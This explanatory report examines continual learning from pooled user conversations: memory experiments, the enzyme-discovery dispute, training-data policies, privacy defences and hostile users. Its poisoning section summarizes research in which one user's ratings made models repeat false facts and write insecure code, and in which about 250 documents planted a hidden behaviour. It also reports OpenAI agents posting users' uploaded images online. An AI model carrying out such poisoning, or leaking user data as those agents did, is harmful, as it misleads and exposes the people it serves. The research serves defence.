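A simple calculation shows where pooling helps most. Suppose a problem comes up in a share p of conversations, independently of one another. The chance that n conversations all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Conversations | Problem in 1 of 1,000 | Problem in 1 of 100,000 | Problem in 1 of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
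| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 100,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A consultant who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 1% chance each year of meeting a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A company that pools a million conversations has an advantage over any single worker because it will almost certainly see the problem, on average ten times.

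Another nine million conversations would add little to what the company knows about that problem, but they would contain rarer problems. How much these matter depends on what share of conversations they make up together. Suppose there are 10 problems that each occur in 1 of 1,000 conversations, 100 that each occur in 1 of 10,000, 1,000 that each occur in 1 of 100,000, and so on for a few more steps. Each group makes up 1% of conversations. Ten times as much data lets the company learn about roughly one more group, so it sees about ten times as many different problems but prepares its model for only another 1% of conversations.

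Patel's doubt therefore seems right for the average conversation, but it may be wrong for work in which rare problems are unusually harmful. For example, a tax error that occurs once in a million conversations can do more damage than a thousand badly written emails.

The table is also optimistic, because a log can contain a problem without containing its solution. Most users who get a bad answer don't complain, and few of those who do can explain what the right answer would have been. If one in a hundred users who get a bad answer explains the right one, a problem that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations is explained in only 1 of 10 million. A million conversations then have a 9.5% chance of containing even one explanation, and the developer would have no second one to compare it with.

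### Stored notes or new weights

Lambert, whose textbook the first section introduced, disagrees with Patel about what models need. He sees continual learning mainly as a problem of building better systems around a model. In his view, AI systems needn't learn the way employees do, just as aeroplanes don't fly the way birds do. If software gathers the records of someone's work and gives the model the relevant ones, along with enough computing power to reason about them, the result should look like learning on the job. In 2025 he expected this to take about two years, though he thought models would need further training for especially hard work, such as original biological research.

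Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to this disagreement. One found that stored notes can be very useful when a problem recurs, and the other found that they barely helped with new kinds of problems.

#### Shared notes for bank agents

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave AI agents a shared memory and left their weights unchanged. The agents had to solve 97 problems for simulated bank customers. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 documents, which the agents could search. The agent tried each problem four times, in a new conversation each time, and went through all the others before repeating one.

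After each conversation, the agent wrote down a lesson it could look up later, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers then let each of two models read the lessons the other had written from these corrections.

| Model and memory | Average success rate | Problems solved at least once |
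|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, told only success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate to 2.6 times its original level, and bare verdicts raised it to 1.6 times. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 problems it had never solved without memory, and with verdicts it solved 5. Some of those five may have been luck, since a model that fails a problem four times might still solve it on a later try. A second run without memory would have shown how often that happens.

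The exchange of notes is good evidence that one agent's knowledge can help another without any training. Even Sonnet improved by reading notes from a model whose success rate without memory was about a quarter of Sonnet's. This supports Lambert's view and is close to Patel's hope that copies will share what they learn.

But the most useful notes came from corrections, which contained the answers, and the agents had little success applying a lesson from one problem to another. Late in the first round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other problems. Yet with corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 problems on its first attempts, compared with 6 without memory, a difference that chance could explain. Tablan and colleagues suspect that lessons carried over poorly because each problem in the test depends on its own rule.

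The feedback was also perfect, unlike users' feedback, and the researchers ran each version only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

#### Puzzles from one, two or four users

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) used ARC puzzles to compare stored notes with training. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule from examples. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so a model can't solve them just by recalling facts about a subject.

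For each puzzle, the system could request up to eight examples and make up to eight attempts. Each example or wrong attempt used one point from a budget of 16, and failing to solve the puzzle used all 16. A system that had learned something useful should therefore use less of the budget.

One user brought 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, each reused with new grids. The researchers then stopped all learning and tested the system on new puzzles with the same rules and on 100 puzzles with unseen rules. They measured how much less of the budget it used than a copy that had kept nothing from the 200 puzzles.

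No system that relied on stored notes measurably reduced its budget use on the unseen rules. This included Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller of the two main models, even when it used notes written by the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Notes could work well on familiar rules, where GLM-5.3 Flash used 74% less of the budget when instructed to write, test and save a program for each rule.

The notes' weak results without those instructions were partly due to poor software. In one set-up, GLM-5.3 Flash had written down every rule, but the software showed it the right one on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a rule came back. That fits Lambert's point about building better systems, but it doesn't explain why a full set of working programs for 25 rules didn't measurably help Qwen with other rules made from the same building blocks.

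Qwen did improve on unseen rules after researchers trained an adapter for it to imitate what GLM-5.3 Flash would have done in the same situations. On those rules, the trained model used 60% of the budget instead of 85%, a 29% reduction, and solved about 49 of the 100 puzzles instead of 19.

They repeated this with two and four users, each with 25 different rules. All the users shared one model, which learned from everyone's puzzles.

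| Users | Rules practised | Saved on practised rules | Saved on unseen rules | 95% interval for unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 57% | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| 2 | 50 | 55% | 40% | 34% to 47% |
| 4 | 100 | 51% | 39% | 33% to 46% |

Adding the second user's puzzles made the model better at rules it had never seen, but adding the third and fourth users' puzzles didn't improve it further. This looks like the diminishing returns Patel expected, but three results from one small model aren't enough to tell where returns generally start to diminish. Each extra user also added 200 puzzles, so the improvement may have come from more practice rather than more variety.

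The training records suggest that the model soon stopped learning anything new from one user's puzzles. With one user, the system kept the old version of the model at 152 of 177 possible updates, because more training did not improve its results on held-out games. With four users, the system updated the model about a third of the time.

These "users" supplied only puzzles, with no complaints, corrections or thanks. Qwen learned from about 21,000 replies by GLM-5.3 Flash, which could already solve about 94% of the unseen puzzles and had extra playing instructions that Qwen did not receive. The experiment shows a weaker model acquiring a stronger model's skill, but gives no evidence that Qwen could have learned that skill from users' reactions.

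Lenton and colleagues also tried training Qwen only on whether it had solved each puzzle. It learned from the first few puzzles it solved and then stopped improving. A self-distillation method failed too, because Qwen often treated the teacher's suggested move as one it had already made.

Some of what Qwen learned from its teacher was how to operate the software. Before training, it solved 18 unseen puzzles with the software's tools and 31 in a simpler set-up without them. Giving it the teacher's playing instructions raised its score with the tools to between 22 and 33, still well below the 47 to 52 it reached after training. So training gave a model of this size a skill that instructions alone did not, though a more capable model might benefit more from instructions.

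### Learning from an agent's own experience

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agrees with Patel that a model's weights have to keep changing. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. But in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that an agent should learn mainly from its own experience.

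Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, not least because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Human writing and human-designed simulations cover only what people knew or thought to include.

Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how to fly this way before anyone could write good training data for it. A drone that learned from its own flights could work it out by trial and error. Pooled conversations would not help much if none of the users knew the answer.

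#### Javed's objection to pooling

Javed accepts that Cursor's Tab and Composer are examples of continual learning, but he calls their method very inefficient because someone who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with 100,000 other people teaching it other things. He would rather teach his own version of the model.

Sutton also explains why companies use large batches of examples from many people. Updating a whole model on one example damages much of what it already knows, and a varied batch limits the damage. He believes that better algorithms can prevent this forgetting. One idea is to give every weight its own learning rate, so that a new example changes a few weights a lot and most hardly at all. Another, called continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights to the network so that its units stay varied.

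This solution is still only a plan for language models. Javed says developers would need to train a new model from the start rather than simply apply the methods to an existing one. The two are also describing their own company's programme to an investment firm.

Personal versions would also be inefficient to run. A computer runs a model efficiently when it answers thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that serving one person with their own full set of weights might take over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. Small adapters would avoid much of this extra computation if they could hold everything the model needed to learn.

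Javed doubts that one system could ever learn everything, and expects many systems that each learn from their own experience. As the earlier table shows, each system would then see rare problems less often than a pool would. An agent that handles 1,000 conversations a year would take a century, on average, to meet a problem that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations. Pooling is therefore better for learning about problems that few workplaces ever see, although a personal version is better for facts about one workplace.

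A chat log records only a little of what Sutton means by experience. It contains the model's answers and users' replies, but usually not what happened in the world. In the SUMIF example, the log contains the user's thanks but not the wrong total.

### Who knew about the enzyme system?

A dispute in autumn 2026 raised the question of whether an AI system had learned something from one group of users and presented it as a discovery. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system lies next to a series of DNA repeats whose pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

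About 950 Claude agents searched a very large DNA database. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the agents took 21 hours to find a pattern around a known enzyme, and Anthropic believed nobody had catalogued the pattern. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the company didn't know what the system does.

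Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the enzyme system that Claude was reported to have discovered. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish report on the dispute, says that Mestre had worked on the system for four years, often with Claude's help, and had given Claude important findings. He suspected that Anthropic's discovery had drawn on this work.

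Mestre stopped short of accusing Anthropic of deliberate copying. In the October CNN story *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than the company suggested.

In a New York Times story that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied using the conversations. It said that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team had no access to them. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway.

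#### What the match can and can't show

Mestre's team had the result first and had told Claude about it, but this doesn't show that Claude learned it from them. Two groups that look for unusual repeats in the same kind of DNA data can find the same pattern independently, so one would expect a match whether or not the information had leaked.

Better evidence would be a detail in Claude's work that couldn't have come from the DNA data, such as a mistake or an invented name from the team's private notes. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team's first relevant conversation. If that model found the pattern under the same instructions, training on the chats wouldn't be needed to explain the finding.

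How closely Anthropic's scientists steered the search remains unknown. Outsiders can't check the company's statement about transcripts without seeing its training data and access records, but there is no public evidence that the statement is false.

Neither account supports the claim that pooled conversations lead to discoveries. If Claude learned the pattern from the Copenhagen team, training passed on something a few users already knew. Otherwise, the finding came from searching DNA records, not from users' conversations.

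Some biologists also objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* describes a widely shared post in which one biologist wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what the system does, which takes laboratory experiments.

### Why discovery needs more than users' reactions

Pooled conversations could, in principle, reveal something that no user knew. Suppose 50 shop owners who use the same till complain in the same week that their totals are wrong. None of them knows that a software update has changed how the till writes the months, but anyone who compared the conversations might guess. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly compare conversations. It turns each one into a separate example, and the complaints might only make the model a little less likely to suggest certain formulas. A person or a program would have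 to compare the logs, propose a cause and test it on a till. Neither *Learning on the Job* nor *Continual-ARC* tests anything like this.

Learning is easier when a program can check each result. Sutton points out in the Sequoia Capital interview that the rules are known in games and mathematics. A computer can work out what follows from a move in Go or a step in a formal proof. A model can therefore try things that no person has tried and find out which work, without waiting for a person to judge them.

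The difference is largest when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. By the formula above, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one solution, and on average they produce five. A program that checks answers perfectly will pick out exactly those solutions, and training can make similar answers more likely.

Now suppose that users judge the same 5,000 answers, approving 90% of the right ones and only 2% of the wrong ones.

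| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 5 | 4,995 |
| Approved by a perfect checking program | 5 | 0 |
| Approved by users | 4.5 | 100 |

Only about 4% of the answers that users approved are right, so training on them would mostly teach mistakes. As with rare praise, collecting more reactions does not change that percentage. The company would also have had to give nearly 5,000 people a wrong answer to collect this data.

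A perfect check isn't enough either if the model almost never succeeds. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen on wins alone stalled even though every verdict was correct. A user's explanation can help by raising the chance of success. If a hint turns one success in 1,000 attempts into one in ten, checking soon yields plenty of right answers. The model still has to understand the hint, which is also what limits self-distillation.

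Developers could therefore combine conversations with automatic checks. For example, a developer could take thousands of spreadsheet questions from the logs and train the model to answer them until its formulas gave the right totals on test tables. Users would supply realistic problems and some useful facts, such as how a particular till writes "March", and the developer would use the tests to choose which answers the model learned from.

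Javed's objection to simulations would apply to this too, since people would have to design the tests or at least make sure they were sound. Many requests have no such test, and a new idea in biology may take months of laboratory work to test.

To show that conversations had led to a discovery, a developer would need problems that the earlier model could not solve and that nobody had solved in the logs. The developer would also have to train the new model without a stronger model's answers. If the new model then solved some of the problems, and a program or an experiment confirmed the solutions, that would be good evidence.

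## Consent, privacy and deliberate manipulation of the data

A company can learn how the shop owner's till writes "March" only if it is allowed to train on that conversation. People with rare knowledge may prefer to keep it out of a company's records, as Mestre did after the enzyme dispute. Even with permission, learning from one person is risky because the model may repeat that person's private details, or the person may be lying. Many defences against these two problems limit how much a model can learn from any single user, including a lone expert.

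### What companies do with conversations

The large developers generally train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and exclude those from business accounts unless the customer agrees. The table compares the current rules in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's help page on its Copilot assistant.

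| Company | Personal chats | Work accounts | What opting out covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used by default | Not used by default | New conversations |
| Anthropic | Used if the user allows it | Not used by default | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs |
| Google | Used while "Keep Activity" is on | May have separate terms | Future chats |
| Microsoft | Used unless the user opts out | Not used | Future conversations |

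Meta also trains on people's interactions with its AI features, and adds new ones continuously. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could then opt out, though Meta said it would not use deleted conversations for future training.

Pressing a feedback button can override an opt-out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, under which the company stores the conversation for up to five years. Google collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats. The rule can also apply to business accounts, but the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says an organisation can turn the buttons off for its members.

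Safety work is another exception to users' training opt-outs. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that its safeguards team uses, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if the user has turned training off.

Anthropic and Google treat deleted conversations differently. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. It keeps other chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. Google has human reviewers read some chats. It disconnects these from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

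### A study of six developers' policies

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the rules of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents as of May 2025, including help pages linked from the privacy policies or the chatbots. They labelled each passage by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's labels.

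The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some chats indefinitely. Four companies appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only for teenagers who opted in.

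The study covers what companies' policies allow, which may be more than the companies actually do. When a policy said that a company "may" train on chats, King and colleagues assumed that the company did unless another passage ruled this out.

Several rules have changed since May 2025. Anthropic used to train only on chats from consumers who had opted in, but in August 2025 it began asking every consumer to choose whether to allow training. King and colleagues, who added this change to their paper before publication, count the new system as opt-out, while Anthropic presents it as the user's choice. The practical difference depends on the switch's initial setting, because most people leave defaults alone. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes up to July 2026, and users can still choose whether to allow training.

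King and colleagues found that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from its training data, but it now includes files after trying to remove identifying details. Its promise to people who opt out also looks narrower than before. Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024) quoted the company as excluding "past, present, and future consumer data", whereas the current wording covers only future conversations.

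In the policies that King and colleagues read, only Microsoft described removing specific personal details from chats before training. OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. Google's rules are now easier to determine. King and colleagues say in their text that Google offered no clear way to opt out, but in their table that it did. The current notice describes the Keep Activity switch plainly.

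### How the rules shape the data

Leaving out business accounts removes a lot of the professional work that a model would need to learn difficult jobs, though some remains because people also work through personal accounts. AI companies also invite business customers to share data. OpenAI asks API customers for their inputs, outputs and test data, and Anthropic has a Development Partner Program. The customers who accept are probably those whose data is least sensitive to share with a supplier.

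Opting out can distort consumer data in the same way. Suppose 10% of users discuss confidential work, and 60% of them opt out, compared with 10% of everyone else. Users who discuss confidential work then make up less than 5% of those who remain. Reweighting can't fully correct this, because the members of that group who stayed may have less sensitive work than those who left.

Other rules keep particular subjects or places out of the data. People can hold their most private conversations in temporary chats, which OpenAI and Google don't use for training. Microsoft doesn't train on Copilot conversations from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Under the feedback exception, someone who has opted out appears in the data only after pressing a feedback button, so the developer sees what delighted or annoyed that person but none of their ordinary conversations.

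King and colleagues recommend that companies train only on chats from people who have opted in. Estimates for common questions would lose little precision. In the first section's example, cutting a million votes to 50,000 would raise the standard error from 0.05 to 0.22 percentage points, still far less than the 3 points of inflation from a friendly tone. Rare problems would be easier to miss, since one that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50,000. People who opt in may also be less typical than people who never change the setting.

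### Why a model can repeat private text

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example. For ordinary sentences, the model can do this by learning general patterns of language. No pattern predicts a customer's account number, so the model can only get better at predicting it by storing the number in its weights, which researchers call memorization.

Suppose a conversation contains a ten-digit account number. A model that was not trained on that number has a 1 in 10 chance of producing each digit correctly, and a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing all ten. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.95, the model will produce the full number about 60% of the time when given the text before it.

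In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages of training data word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. King and colleagues add that people have repeatedly got around companies' safeguards against such extraction.

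Microsoft says that it trains its models to learn "general relationships in language, not to memorize specific conversations", and that it tests and filters them to prevent them from reproducing training data. That is a fair description of the aim, but GPT-2 memorized phone numbers even though its developers hadn't intended it to. GPT-2 learned from web pages, so this result doesn't show how often a current assistant would repeat another user's chat. Models memorize repeated text more readily, so removing duplicates from the training data reduces the risk.

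#### Why removing names is not enough

A program can find most names and phone numbers, but a combination of ordinary facts can also identify someone. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 1 in 1,000 is a baker, 1 in 100 has a certain illness and 1 in 50 has twins. If these facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit all three is 0.2, so a chat that mentions all three probably identifies one person.

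Conversations contain many facts of this kind because people explain their circumstances to get a better answer. King and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions having HIV and how they caught it. A filter that removed all such details would also remove much of what makes the conversation useful. For instance, if it deleted the make of the shop owner's till, nobody could learn which tills write "Mar".

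Private data can also leak before a model has memorized anything. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing systems sent data to outside websites. In 53 instances, the agents took images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites under unlisted links. The users had not opted out of training. OpenAI had most of the images removed, but some were still online when the story appeared in September 2026.

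#### Why deleting a log doesn't undo training

After a user opts out, Anthropic stops using that person's stored chats in future training runs, but the data remain in models it has already trained and in training that has already started. Each conversation slightly changes a huge number of weights, and every later update starts from the changed weights, so a developer can't remove a conversation by taking out one part of the trained model.

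The sure way to remove a conversation's effect is to go back to a version of the model that had not yet been trained on it and repeat the later training without it. That might be practical for one of Cursor's five-hour cycles but not for every deletion request. The conversation may also have influenced a reward model, which then influenced several later assistants. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it, but none of the three was a large developer of language models.

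Another approach keeps contributions separate from the start. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data are active. Each owner trains a separate module, and the developer can run the model without it. This suits an organisation with a large collection of documents, but it suits individual chat users less well because each produces very little data.

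### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain user's logs and the other doesn't. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

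P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The developer chooses ε and δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Apart from δ, one user's logs can't change the probability of any outcome if ε is 0, and can multiply it by at most 2.72 if ε is 1.

To obscure any one user's effect on the model, the developer calculates the change each user's data would make to the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds random noise. Suppose no user can change a weight by more than 1 unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The noise hides one user's change, but changes from 1,000 users in the same direction still stand out clearly.

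#### What this does to a lone expert

The same limit applies to useful knowledge. Suppose a model trained without any messages about the till would warn about "Mar" in 0.1% of relevant answers. For simplicity, let ε be 1 and δ be 0. Adding messages from k users can then multiply that probability by at most e^k, because each user can multiply it by at most e.

| Shop owners who explain the problem | Highest possible chance of the warning |
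|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 7 or more | No limit |

These are upper limits, so the model might still learn nothing from seven explanations. But it can't learn much from one, however clear and correct it is. The formula limits learning from a discovery as strictly as learning from a secret, because in both cases only one user contributed the information.

The effect of the privacy guarantee depends heavily on whether it covers a whole user or a single conversation. If ε is 0.1 for each conversation, one conversation can raise the probability of an outcome by about 10%. Someone with 60 conversations, the median in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, has a combined ε of 6, which allows a 403-fold increase. A per-conversation guarantee therefore makes it much easier to learn from an expert who repeats a point across conversations, but protects that person's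 secrets much less.

Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion weights, with this protection from the start, using an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google tested whether the model would continue passages from its training data and found no detectable memorization. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. According to Google, a fact that appears in only one training sequence has essentially no effect on VaultGemma's answers, which is the effect in the table. An assistant already trained on public text would need this protection only while it trained on conversations, so its performance might suffer less.

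### Federated learning

In federated learning, the raw data stay on users' devices. A server sends each device a copy of the model, and the device trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes from many devices and repeats the process with the updated model.

Google uses federated learning for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report training and releasing more than twenty language models, each with a formal privacy guarantee. Federated learning suits a keyboard because the models are small enough for a phone and the next word the user types shows whether a prediction was right.

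Larger models can benefit from federated fine-tuning too. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with training language models on one participant's data alone, and every federated method tested did better. On a financial test, a federated version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights outperformed GPT-4. This is good evidence that participants can benefit from each other's data without exchanging the text. However, the researchers simulated the participants by dividing up existing datasets, whose examples were cleaner than users' conversations.

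Federated learning offers less to a company that runs a large assistant. The model is too big for a phone, so the user's messages already pass through the company's servers. Federated learning could keep later evidence on the device, such as whether the shop owner corrected the total, but the company would still have most of the conversation.

Federated learning doesn't prevent memorization, since the finished model can still repeat what it learned from one device. The model changes a device sends can also reveal some of its data, which is why Google added differential privacy. And because the engineers never see the conversations, they can't easily check whether a "thank you" followed a failure or whether someone is deliberately giving the model false information.

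### Users who mislead the model on purpose

Some people give false feedback as a joke, some want to make a chatbot say offensive things, and others might hope to promote a product or spread a false story. Unlike the mistakes described in earlier sections, their feedback can all push the chatbot in a direction that someone has chosen.

#### BlenderBot 3x

When Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022, some users tried to help it, while others tried to trick it into toxic or useless replies. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, BlenderBot 3x, which Meta's researchers trained on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. The researchers developed ways to learn from the helpful users and not from those trying to trick the chatbot. People preferred BlenderBot 3x to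 BlenderBot 3 in conversation, and it gave safer replies in difficult situations.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), compared methods that judge each message separately with methods that judge each user. Judging users worked best in a variety of settings, because hostile users tend to be hostile repeatedly.

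Checking several labels from each user can separate hostile users from honest ones more reliably than checking one. Suppose honest users mislabel 10% of answers, hostile users mislabel 80%, and the developer can identify wrong labels with a trusted test. If the developer checks one label from each user and rejects everyone who got it wrong, it would reject 80% of hostile users and 10% of honest ones. If it checks ten labels from each user and rejects those who got at least five wrong, it would reject 99.4% of hostile users and only 0.2% of honest ones.

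Most people never give ten labels, though. Privacy rules can also hide which labels came from the same person. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine the feedback with that user's other conversations.

#### What research on poisoning has found

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a single user who could only write prompts and rate answers could change what a model later told other people. After training on that user's ratings, models repeated invented facts and false financial news, and were more likely to write code with security flaws. The researchers trained the models themselves, so the study does not show that such an attack would get past a company's filters.

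Pooling dilutes false feedback, but this may protect a model less than expected. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The study used documents in the initial training rather than users' ratings, and the behaviour was mostly harmless. But the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a company can't assume that a larger log is safer.

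#### What the defences cost

Limiting how much any one account can contribute costs ordinary users little, but it doesn't stop someone who controls many accounts.

A developer can also remove accounts that look hostile. Suppose 2% of users are hostile, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Removing everyone it flags cuts the hostile share to about 0.4%, but three quarters of those removed are honest. These honest users may be the ones with unusual requests or opinions, and a model trained without their conversations would serve them worse.

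A stricter rule is to learn a new fact only after several unconnected users have reported it. The previous section considered a problem that users explain in 1 of 10 million conversations. A log of 10 million conversations has a 63% chance of containing at least one explanation but only a 0.4% chance of containing at least five. In a log of 100 million, the chance of at least five is 97%. Requiring five reports would therefore take about ten times as much data to learn the same fact, and would exclude anything that only one person knows.

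Tests before release can catch some of what gets through, such as insecure code or a known false claim. They are much less likely to find a false statement about a subject nobody thought to test.

To avoid losing what a lone expert knows, a developer can check the claim in an unusual message instead of training on the message directly. An engineer could check the shop owner's message by looking at a file from the same make of till. If the file contained "Mar", the engineer could write a training example that explains the problem without mentioning the shop or its owner. This would protect the owner's privacy better and keep out most lies, but someone has to notice the message, have permission to read it and know how to test it.
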